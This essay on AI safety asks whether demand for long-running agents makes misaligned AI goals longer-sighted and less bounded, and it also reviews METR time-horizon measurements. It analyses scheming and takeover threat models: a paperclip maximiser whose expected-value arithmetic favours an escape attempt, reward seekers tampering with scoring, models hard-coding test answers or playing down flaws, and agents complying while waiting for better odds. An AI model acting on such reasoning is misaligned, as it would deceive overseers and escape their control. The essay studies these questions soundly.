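# Will demand for long-running AI agents make short-sighted and bounded AI goals rarer?

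## The question and the argument behind it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue an assigned objective over many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. An agent assigned to fix a fault in a company's software opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and tries again, without needing a human to step in. Developers now build agents that work like this for hours or days, and some keep notes from one session to the next.

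Safety researchers have long worried that an AI system could end up with a goal its makers did not intend. How much that matters depends on the goal. Some unintended goals concern only the task at hand or are soon satisfied, so they give an AI little reason to resist being corrected or switched off. Such goals may become rarer if companies train and sell agents for ever longer work. But working on longer tasks need not make an agent care about outcomes further into the future.

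### How reward shapes an agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers first fit to predict text. They then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a scoring procedure, such as a program that tests the code or a second model that grades the work, turns the result into a number called the reward. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actions that preceded a high reward more likely in similar situations. This cycle repeats many times.

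Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from a group that works on AI safety, gives the formula for how much credit each action gets in the basic version of the method. The algorithm reinforces the action at step *t* in proportion to its return:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With language models, developers usually give a single reward at the end. If they apply no discount (γ = 1), every action has the same return. For example, if an agent takes 200 steps to repair the fault and the tests pass, opening the first file gets as much credit as making the final edit.

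A training episode is the stretch of activity whose results determine the reward. Redwood Research defines it by shared reward, so an episode need not match a transcript. If developers grade an agent once for its work and separately for how honestly it reviews that work, one transcript contains two episodes. If they grade several transcripts on a combined result, those transcripts form one episode. In *Scheming AIs*, a long study of whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) warns that developers may call a game of chess or a chat with a user an "episode" because it looks like a natural unit, even though training pushes the model to care about a longer stretch. The length of an episode depends on how long after an action its consequences can still affect the update to the parameters.

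Training rewards behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. A coding agent that scores well might be aiming at software that works, at tests that pass, or at the score itself. If all three goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the score doesn't show which one the agent has. The difference matters when the agent finds a way to pass the tests without fixing anything. A misaligned goal is one that leads the model to act against what its developers and users want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* mentions current models that take shortcuts such as writing the expected test answers directly into the code, training on the data meant for the final test, or playing down problems in their own work.

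Carlsmith says an AI has a "goal" when people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as making plans towards an outcome. He concedes that this is not an innocuous assumption to make about a neural network, and Redwood Research likewise regards the misalignment of present models as still somewhat incoherent. Saying that an AI "wants" or "cares" is shorthand for the same kind of prediction.

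### Two misaligned agents

Consider two agents with goals that nobody intended. One wants a high score on today's task and nothing else. Carlsmith calls this a reward-on-the-episode seeker; "on-episode reward seeker" is a little shorter. The other wants as many paperclips as possible for as long as possible, and can be called the maximiser. (Paperclips are the traditional example in this literature. Any quantity would do.)

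Both agents have learned that the staff will switch them off tonight and retrain them tomorrow. The on-episode reward seeker loses nothing, because it will have its score by tonight and nothing that happens later matters to it. The maximiser loses almost everything, because being switched off ends its production and retraining may produce a successor that does not care about paperclips.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the difference is. Suppose the maximiser makes one unit a day, and an attempt to escape control has a 1% chance of success. If the attempt works, the maximiser gets 10,000 further days of production, and if it fails, none. Compliance is worth one unit, today's, while the attempt is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units on average. An on-episode reward seeker facing the same odds would place no value on the 10,000 days, and the attempt would risk a score it could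 get by doing the work.

The maximiser's reason also doesn't depend on its task or on how well its overseers treat it. It is a standing reason, one the maximiser will still have tomorrow, and it can also lead a capable maximiser to behave well for now and wait for better odds. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of loss-of-control scenarios, traces the danger in one of them to misalignment combined with self-preservation as a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning a means that serves many different ends. However, self-preservation serves an end only if that end lies in the future.

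The maximiser's goal causes trouble both because it extends far into the future and because it has no limit. A myopic goal concerns only the near future, and a bounded goal has a limit past which more adds no value. Carlsmith compares maximising the number of paperclips across all of time and space with making three to five of them before five o'clock, and notes that an agent can get over 99% of the value available from the smaller goal without seizing anything.

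Timing also affects what a reward seeker has reason to do. Carlsmith supposes that no AI could take over, or seize the process that assigns reward, for at least six months. An on-episode reward seeker with episodes shorter than that would have no incentive to help prepare such an attempt, and it would have an incentive to report another AI's preparations if doing so could earn it reward. Redwood Research similarly argues that copies of a single model would readily inform on one another, because each copy wants reward for itself. People can also easily get a reward seeker to cooperate, because they give up very little by giving it what it wants.

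The on-episode reward seeker is still not safe. It has a reason to tamper with the scoring during its episode, and longer episodes give it more opportunity. A goal that sounds short-term can also turn out to be long-term. Carlsmith points out that if a model wants the number recorded as its reward never to be edited, it must guard a database indefinitely. Redwood Research expects that sufficiently capable models would at some point take control just to secure even a modest score. In the meantime, it worries about models producing work that looks good only where someone checks it. The myopic agent's advantage is a matter of degree, and it is greatest while episodes are short and capabilities are limited.

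### The argument in four premises

Why should business have any bearing on which of these agents developers end up with? The argument runs as follows.

1. Customers pay for longer autonomous work.
2. Developers therefore train agents for such work and equip them for it, for instance with memory that persists between sessions.
3. That training and equipment lengthen the agents' goals or remove their bounds.
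4. The effect is large enough to make myopic and bounded misaligned goals rarer.

Carlsmith made nearly all of this argument in 2023. He wrote that people want AI to pursue aims such as a company's profit over the coming year, so they will plausibly train AI systems to do that. He thought this training would make the systems more likely to acquire goals that outlast the episode. He added that demand for AI that pursues next year's profit does not imply demand for AI that cares about the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion.

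Evidence on premises 1 and 2 includes sales, usage records, measurements of what agents can finish, and developers' accounts of their own training. The length of software and research tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The tasks AI can complete reliably are shorter. As of February, AI could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Research has also turned to longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) surveys 1,547 papers from 2024 to 2026 on what goes wrong when a task is too long for a single attempt or for the amount of text a model can take in at once.

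Developers also say outright that they train models for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and tested internally. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, paused access, and restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring of whole runs. OpenAI explained that such models can solve hard, open-ended problems, but that their persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This is good evidence that developers train for long tasks, but much weaker evidence about goals, because an agent that cares only about its present task may also pursue it with great persistence, past obstacles that its users meant it to respect.

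Premise 3 is the disputed one. Sales figures and measurements of task length don't show how far into the future an agent cares about outcomes, and direct measurement has barely begun. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tries to find where a model represents a preference between sooner and later outcomes. The case for the premise therefore rests largely on reasoning about mechanisms, and it has two parts.

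One half of the argument concerns training. Carlsmith thinks that training on long episodes, a month for example, makes a goal that outlasts the episode "at least somewhat" more likely. Such training gives a model more practice in thinking about distant consequences, and a lasting goal could build on that habit. He calls part of his intuition hazy, and the main reason he gives for doubt is that training on month-long episodes doesn't reward a model for caring about what happens after the month, and penalises such care whenever it reduces reward within the month.

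The other half of the argument concerns agents' equipment, such as persistent memory and shared context. Redwood Research describes how an agent could start out myopic and change during use. One running copy might adopt an ambitious aim, by chance or because its assignment was ambitious, and pass it to other copies through persistent memory or shared context. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a short essay on predicting AI motivations, draws a similar analogy with human culture. It suggests that people get much of what they want from one another rather than from evolution, and that AI motivations may likewise change during use once memory and communication between copies improve. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, but the mechanism it describes has the advantage of requiring no change in the reward.

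Carlsmith challenges both halves of the argument with a deliberately artificial example. Someone wants to earn a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and does not know how. An AI that cares only about approval for its next suggestion could still get them there, if they can recognise a good next step and the AI cannot seize control of the approval. The AI's own goal ends with each suggestion, even though the person's project lasts a year. If much commercial work can be done this way, customers can have their long projects without anyone building an AI with long-term goals. Carlsmith still expects that people may well train AI systems to have such goals, and he lists as a fair concern that the step-by-step arrangement may not compete with training directly for the distant result.

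Premise 4 could fail even if longer training does lengthen goals, because the effect might be slight or other pressures on developers might outweigh it. Whether premise 4 holds also depends on what "rarer" means.

### Three ways to count "rarer"

The share of AIs with short-sighted or bounded goals could be measured by counting distinct models, running copies of those models, or the hours those copies work. Suppose every model in an imaginary market is misaligned. In the first year, eight models have short or bounded goals and two have long, unbounded ones. They run as 1,000 copies, 800 of them with short or bounded goals, and each copy works one hour a day.

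In the second year, the ten models and their goals are unchanged. The short-goal models have become popular for small jobs and now run as 1,800 copies, each still running for an hour a day. The long-goal models still run as 200 copies, but customers now use them for projects that keep each copy running for 20 hours a day.

| Count | Short or bounded goals, year 1 | Short or bounded goals, year 2 | Result |
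|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct models | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | No change |
| Running copies | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | More common |
| Hours of work per day | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 1,800 of 5,800 (31%) | Rarer |

The hours that short-goal agents worked rose from 800 to 1,800 a day, while their share of all hours fell from 80% to 31%. So "rarer" has to mean a smaller share, because almost every kind of agent becomes more numerous in a market that grows this fast.

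Each count suits a different purpose. Counting models is the closest test of what training produces, since all copies of a model start from the same parameters. But it would miss changes that happen during use, such as an ambitious aim spreading through the memory of some copies and not others. Detecting those changes requires counting copies. Counting hours comes closest to measuring exposure, which is how long agents with long-term goals have tools and a chance to act on those goals.

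Demand for long-running agents also affects hours more directly than any other count, and in the example the hours changed even though no model's goals did. A fall in the share of hours worked by agents with myopic or bounded goals would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that long training lengthens goals. Customers might only have given the longest jobs to agents that already had long goals.

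## Task length, memory, goal horizon and goal bounds

A company looking for a long-running agent might want one that can do a week's work, run overnight without help, or remember what happened last month. An agent could do all of this without having any goals about what happens tomorrow. It is therefore easy to mistake evidence that demand increases task length, running time or memory for evidence that it makes agents' goals extend further into the future.

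### Six lengths

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. If a skilled engineer would need 40 hours to do this, the task length is 40 hours. METR's "time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Despite its name, it doesn't measure what the model cares about.

The agent's run length is the six hours it takes to finish without anyone stepping in. Its episode length is the length of the jobs it was trained on, each with its own reward, which might have been at most two hours. Its memory span is how far back its stored information reaches, perhaps to a similar job in March.

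Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent considers before it acts. It depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window" as the fewest steps an agent must look ahead to make the best possible choices. Shallow planning can serve a distant outcome. For example, if a trail of coins marks the way out of a maze, an agent that looks only one step ahead can reach an exit 500 steps away.

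An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes for their own sake. Two agents could do the same six hours of work on the database job, with one caring about its score at the end and the other about the state of the company's records in ten years.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Episode length is the hardest of the six to determine from a developer's description, because "episode" has two meanings. Carlsmith calls a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess, the "intuitive" episode. He calls the period over which training actually pushes the model to care about consequences the "incentivized" episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update to the parameters could have responded to anything after 1 July.

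Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a small game. Each day an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode, but if training teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

Krueger and colleagues ran this test with simple agents in 2020. By Carlsmith's account, agents trained with the basic policy-gradient method learned to take. That method strengthens whatever earned more reward within the day, and a gift adds reward only on a later day. Agents trained with Q-learning sometimes learned to give, although Q-learning also ignored reward on later days. Of five agents whose results Carlsmith reprints, three learned to take and two gave almost 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives also usually starts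 the day with a gift, so its average for giving includes many of those 10-unit days.

Selection between agents can also lengthen an episode. Carlsmith imagines developers who have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last would have an advantage, even if the developers call each game an episode. He thinks this outer selection may be a much weaker pressure than the direct updates. He says his grasp of the reinforcement-learning details is hazy and recommends experiments over guesswork.

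Even when measured correctly, the length of an episode does not determine how far ahead a model's goal extends. Carlsmith supposes that developers score a model on the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants to collect coins for only those ten minutes and one that wants to collect coins forever could earn the same reward. Training would not directly push the model to care about what happens after the ten minutes, but it would not prevent the model from doing so.

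A harder case is when supervisors reward a decision today because they expect it to raise profits years from now. If they judge well enough, the model that earns the most reward might be one that actually pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith still classes that as a beyond-episode goal, because the training updates depend on the supervisors' forecast, not on the profits. Developers can therefore deliberately use short episodes to train a model to pursue long-term goals.

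### The arithmetic of a horizon

An agent's concern for the future can stop abruptly or fade. If it stops abruptly at a cut-off *T*, the agent adds up the value of everything that happens before *T* and gives no weight to anything afterwards. An on-episode reward seeker is like this, with *T* at the end of the episode.

In the gradual case each hour of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1:

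V = v_0 + g·v_1 + g²·v_2 + …

Here v_0 is the value of what happens now, v_1 the value of what happens in an hour, and so on. This has the same form as the formula for crediting actions in training, but γ there is a setting in the developers' algorithm, whereas *g* describes what the agent cares about. Developers often leave γ at 1 for language models, but the sum in training ends with the episode, so this setting does not imply that the resulting model cares equally about all of time.

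The weights 1 + g + g² + … add up to 1/(1 − g), and this total is the effective horizon. At g = 0.99 it is 100 hours. A payoff a week away, after 168 hours, keeps 0.99^168 of its weight, or about 18%. Small changes in *g* make a large difference:

| Hourly discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a payoff in a week | Weight of a payoff in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 0.000002% | Practically none |
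| 0.99 | 100 hours (about 4 days) | 18% | Practically none |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours (about 6 weeks) | 85% | 0.02% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) | 98% | 42% |

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that a discount suits a process with a fixed chance of ending at each step, such as a robot that may break down. An agent with g = 0.99 behaves as if there were a 1% chance every hour that nothing afterwards would count, and so as if it had 100 hours left on average.

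The effective horizon is only one convention, though, and others give different figures for the same agent. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the time at which the weight has fallen by half, which is 69 hours at g = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the time that covers all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon is almost 300 hours. Anyone who reports a goal horizon for an AI needs to say which definition they are using.

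The more important point for safety is that discounting never reduces the weight of the future quite to zero. The paperclip maximiser discussed earlier weighed one certain day of production against a 1% chance of 10,000 further days. Without discounting, the escape attempt was worth 100 units and compliance was worth one. With an hourly discount factor of 0.99, each day of delay reduces an outcome's weight by about 21%. All 10,000 days together are then worth only about 3.7 units, and a 1% chance of them is worth 0.037, so the maximiser complies. But if its chance of success rose above about 27%, the attempt would again be worth more than the day's production. Steep discounting therefore restrains an agent only while its chance of escape is low, whereas an agent that gave no weight to anything after tonight would decline at any odds.

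How much a discount changes behaviour also depends on the task. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two simulated agents on small decision problems, one that plans only for reward and one that also gives credit for reducing its uncertainty. Two of the problems, Bandit and Diagnosis, require several observations before the agent commits. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the two agents behaved identically, making about two observations on Bandit and six on Diagnosis. At 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points on Bandit and 7 on Diagnosis. On an easier problem, Tiger, both succeeded at least 99% of the time whatever the discount. The experimenters set these discounts by hand, which nobody can do for a language model's goals. But the Tiger result still matters for measuring a model's horizon, because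 if an agent can do well on a task without looking far ahead, we can't tell from its performance how far ahead it cares.

Some discounts have no fixed horizon. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes agents that divide an outcome's value by a power of the agent's age when the outcome occurs. If the power is 2, an agent that has run for 10 hours gives outcomes about 4 hours ahead half the weight of immediate ones. After 1,000 hours, it gives that half weight to outcomes about 414 hours ahead. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, even though the discounting rule stays the same. If language models discounted like this, longer runs would extend their goal horizons without any further training. There is no evidence here that they do, but the possibility is one reason to measure a model's goals late in a run as well as at the start.

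### Cases where the lengths come apart

A customer-support agent might have a memory of every ticket from the past five years, while its only goal is to close the ticket that is now open. When a customer reports a failed payment, the agent finds that the same customer had the same trouble in 2023 because of a changed billing address. It fixes the address and closes the ticket. Its memory span is five years, but its goal horizon is a few minutes, because it uses the past only as evidence about the present job. With such a short horizon, it has no reason to leave a clear note for next time, or to repair the fault behind ten similar complaints when a quick workaround closes this one, unless its reward depends on future tickets.

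A developer may also want long-sighted goals for a short task. Carlsmith observes that a developer may train a chatbot to be harmless by scoring single conversations, yet want it to refuse to help build a bomb that will not go off for ten years. The developer wants the chatbot to care about that distant harm. A refusal does not prove that the chatbot cares, because a habit of refusing requests about bombs would produce the same reply. So part of the pressure towards longer goals comes from safety training, and would exist even without demand for long-running agents.

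In Carlsmith's example, an AI guides a year-long effort to make a billion dollars while caring only about approval for its next suggestion. This depends on the person who wants the money being able to recognise a good step that they could not have thought of, just as someone may be able to check a proof they could never have found. The AI's best way to win approval is then to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion dollars.

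Carlsmith argues that an AI can steer a year of events this precisely without a final goal that gives it reason to gain power for next year. It does apply its abilities to the distant outcome, but only in the form that the person's short-term supervision rewards. This is his reply to the objection that such steering requires superhuman thinking aimed at a distant goal, which is what people fear. He suggests it may be best to think of the AI as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short horizon. If supervision fails because the AI can persuade the person to approve bad plans, the person gets plans that look good but don't work, which is bad but better than getting plans optimised for an AI takeover.

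He does not claim that this makes the arrangement safe in general. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may lack the control over goals that they would need to build such a planner. He also thinks a strong planner with a short-term goal can fairly easily become a dangerous agent with a long-term one, for instance if somebody connects its plans to a program that carries them out. Still, the example shows that an AI can plan a year ahead with a goal horizon of minutes. Whether agents that finish long jobs on their own would also have such short goals is a separate dispute.

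With some invented but plausible figures, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Task length | Run length | Episode length | Planning depth | Memory span | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Half an hour | Minutes | One ticket | A few steps | Five years | Until the ticket closes |
| Harmless chatbot | Minutes | Seconds | One conversation | One reply | One conversation | Ten years or more, if training works as intended |
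| Billion-dollar planner | A year or more | Minutes per suggestion | One suggestion | A year | A year | Until the next approval |
| Collector of coins for all time | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Minutes | None | Unlimited |

### Where a goal stops

A goal can be bounded by a cut-off in time. It can also be bounded in quantity, so that more of the same adds nothing after a certain point, or in scope, so that only certain things or places count. A bound on effort limits the work, money or computing power that the agent is willing to use. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, combines these ideas by defining a "task" as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort.

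Ordinary assignments lack some of these bounds:

| Assignment | Time | Quantity | Scope | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix this bug" | None | One bug | This program, by implication | None |
| "Make 100 sales by Friday" | Friday | 100 sales | None | None |
| "Keep this service running" | None | At most 100% uptime | One service | None |
| "Grow this business" | None | None | One business, loosely | None |

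"Fix this bug" has an end but no deadline. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* calls this an indefinite-horizon problem, in which the agent will stop after a finite number of steps, but that number isn't known in advance. "Make 100 sales by Friday" limits time and quantity, but it still allows the agent to sell at a ruinous discount or pester every customer in the country.

A goal that is limited in quantity but not in time can give an agent an extremely distant horizon. "Keep this service running" is such a goal, because uptime cannot exceed 100% but the task has no end. How far-sighted the goal is depends on how the agent weighs uptime at different times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists the long-run average of rewards as one alternative to discounting. An agent that cared only about average uptime over an endless future would take the service offline for a month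 in exchange for a permanent improvement of a thousandth of a percentage point, because no finite stretch of time affects an average over infinite time.

"Grow this business" has the fewest limits. Even its scope is loose, since a business can buy other businesses or enter any trade.

People who receive such instructions supply the missing bounds themselves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that language models can do much the same. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence that the model understands unstated limits, but much weaker evidence that an agent will keep to them through days of work with real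 tools, because an agent can understand a limit without being motivated to respect it.

### Why a limited target may not limit effort

None of the four assignments has a bound on effort, and this omission could make their other bounds ineffective. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates the problem with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, correct any mistakes, and then check again. Each test brings less benefit than the one before, but if testing has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

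An invented example shows how the downside of checking determines when an agent stops. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of confidence, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent never stops if checking has no downside. If the downside of each check is as large for the agent as the benefit of 0.05 percentage points of confidence, it runs two checks and stops.

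Bostrom argues that limits on scope and time may fail in a similar way. An agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources elsewhere, because it could use them to plan better for the planet and to defend it. He also argues that steep time discounting may not stop an agent from launching one more probe in 100 million years to collect resources. The discount shrinks the value of what the probe would collect almost to nothing, but it shrinks the value of what the launch would use by about the same factor, so the launch can remain worthwhile. With a firm cut-off, the agent places no value on anything after that point, so later gains can't justify a launch.

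An agent with a firm deadline can still overdo its task before then. Arbital uses an example from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's goal has value 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited in space, time and quantity, but the broomstick can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its eyes or memory might be wrong. Another bucket always raises the probability a little, so a broomstick that maximises expected value (probability times value) keeps pouring.

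Arbital's reply is to change the agent's decision rule. The broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron, instead of seeking the highest probability. Once it has such a plan, it has no reason to add another bucket. A penalty on effort, as in the paperclip example, also removes that reason, but in a different way. The agent still prefers more certainty, but only pursues it while the gain outweighs the penalty.

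The 95% rule leaves gaps. Flooding the workshop also has a more than 95% chance of filling the cauldron, so the rule doesn't prevent flooding, though it gives the broomstick no reason to do it. Arbital adds that some part of the agent's machinery might still try to improve something, such as its use of memory, as far as possible. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion of when such an agent would stop, objects that a goal of reaching a target with a given probability does not seem stable in an AI that can change itself. A rule that accepts any good enough plan may accept one in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximiser. A designer would therefore need further limits on side effects and self-modification.

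Bostrom largely anticipated the reply. His later book *Superintelligence* makes an exception for agents with a special kind of motivation and for goals that penalise sweeping effects on the world. Both sides can therefore agree that a target of 32 paperclips does not by itself prevent excess, and that a suitable bound on effort or required probability would remove this particular reason for it. They may still disagree about how likely real agents are to have such bounds.

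That depends partly on whether real agents maximise expected value. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that they do, and proves from this that power is useful for a wide range of goals. No outcome in his model has a value above 1, so the result requires only that agents prefer better odds, not that they always want more. But he calls the assumption about maximising substantive, and he doubts that sufficient optimisation would turn every agent into such a maximiser. He also finds that the usefulness of power may predict little unless we know an agent's goals, except where absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach.

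Thorstad objects more generally that an agent won't necessarily pursue a resource that would help it reach its goal, let alone do whatever it takes to get it. He writes that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with a second goal, or with any respect for limits, has a reason not to check paperclips forever.

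Even a pure maximiser with a limited target has only a weak reason to seize power in ordinary circumstances. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of its 32 paperclips and has a 1% chance of taking control of enough resources to remove the last 0.1% of doubt. The attempt is worth 0.01 × 0.001, or one part in 100,000, of the value of its goal. If the chance that an angry overseer would destroy the paperclips is even slightly higher than that, the agent does better not to try. In the same position, the maximiser with an unlimited target had 100 units to gain against one. Bostrom says that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may not find it worthwhile. His argument applies most strongly to a system so powerful that it can get more resources with almost no effort, and least to an agent whose users monitor its costs.

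### The assignment and the goal

Everything in the table of assignments is a property of an instruction. It becomes a property of the agent's goal only if the agent comes to care about the instructed outcome for its own sake and with the same limits. In present language agents, as Tarsney describes them, a user gives an objective in plain words, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. The objective is text in the model's input, so changing it takes seconds and doesn't alter the model's parameters.

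An agent with a short-term goal can therefore be given an open-ended assignment. An on-episode reward seeker told to "grow this business" might spend the day answering customers and adjusting prices because that earns a good score tonight. Next year's sales matter to it only as far as tonight's score depends on them. An agent with an open-ended goal can just as well be given a short assignment. The paperclip maximiser, told to "fix this bug", might fix it promptly and well because useful agents are kept in service, which lets it keep pursuing its goal after the bug is fixed.

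Companies can also pursue open-ended aims through a series of limited orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts an AI that follows one limited order after another, which Bostrom calls a "Genie", with a "Sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. A manager could grow a business for decades by giving a Genie a specific piece of work each Monday. The long-term aim is the manager's, and each order gives the agent a natural point to stop or ask.

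An agent that adopts its assignment as a temporary goal falls between these cases. It plans for next year and protects the business against setbacks as long as it is prompted to grow the business, then stops when the prompt changes. Until then, an observer might be unable to tell it from an agent that wants growth for its own sake. A new instruction to wind the business down by the end of the month would separate them, because the agent with the temporary goal would start closing accounts, while the other would have a reason to delay.

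A capable agent with a lasting goal might also recognise that delay would expose it, and so comply while waiting for a better chance. Carlsmith notes that on-episode reward seekers are easier to identify, because a tester can openly offer reward for bad behaviour and see whether the model takes it. Such a model gains nothing by holding back, since it seeks reward only within the current episode. A model with a longer horizon may refuse the offer, but so may a model with no bad goal.

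## How long a task AI agents can finish

Task length is the easiest part of the argument to measure because it doesn't require guessing what an agent cares about. METR gives people and models the same kinds of tasks, times the people, and counts how often the models succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon to express AI capabilities in human terms, because it was unclear what scores on existing tests meant in practice.

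### From human hours to a time horizon

METR first has people with relevant expertise do each task, and records the average time of those who succeed. For tasks without a successful human attempt, it estimates the time. The January 2026 version of the measure uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and research.

A model then attempts the tasks, and a program scores each attempt. METR reported in a 2025 summary of its work that how long a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

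Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that falls from near 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones. It can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* grows. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 0.8. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that many real tasks need a success rate above 50%.

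The gap between the two thresholds can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.58, and with it the rest of the curve:

| Time the task takes a human | Implied chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
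|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. But the table shows that the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was almost eleven. The model must therefore fail some half-hour tasks even though it can finish some that take a full day, so length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is.

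### The trend in time horizons

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, begins with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The later values below come from METR's January revision, except the last, which Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after joining METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
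|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on the starting year. Across the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. For models since 2023 the doubling time was 131 days, or a factor of seven a year, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days, or a factor of 17. The estimated rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for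 two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the recent trend look steeper although the models had not changed.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do, and the suite needs plenty of those to place an upper limit on a model's ability. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

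Even so, Cotra treats the result as a surprise. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought it would exceed 100 hours on similar software tasks, if anyone could still measure it.

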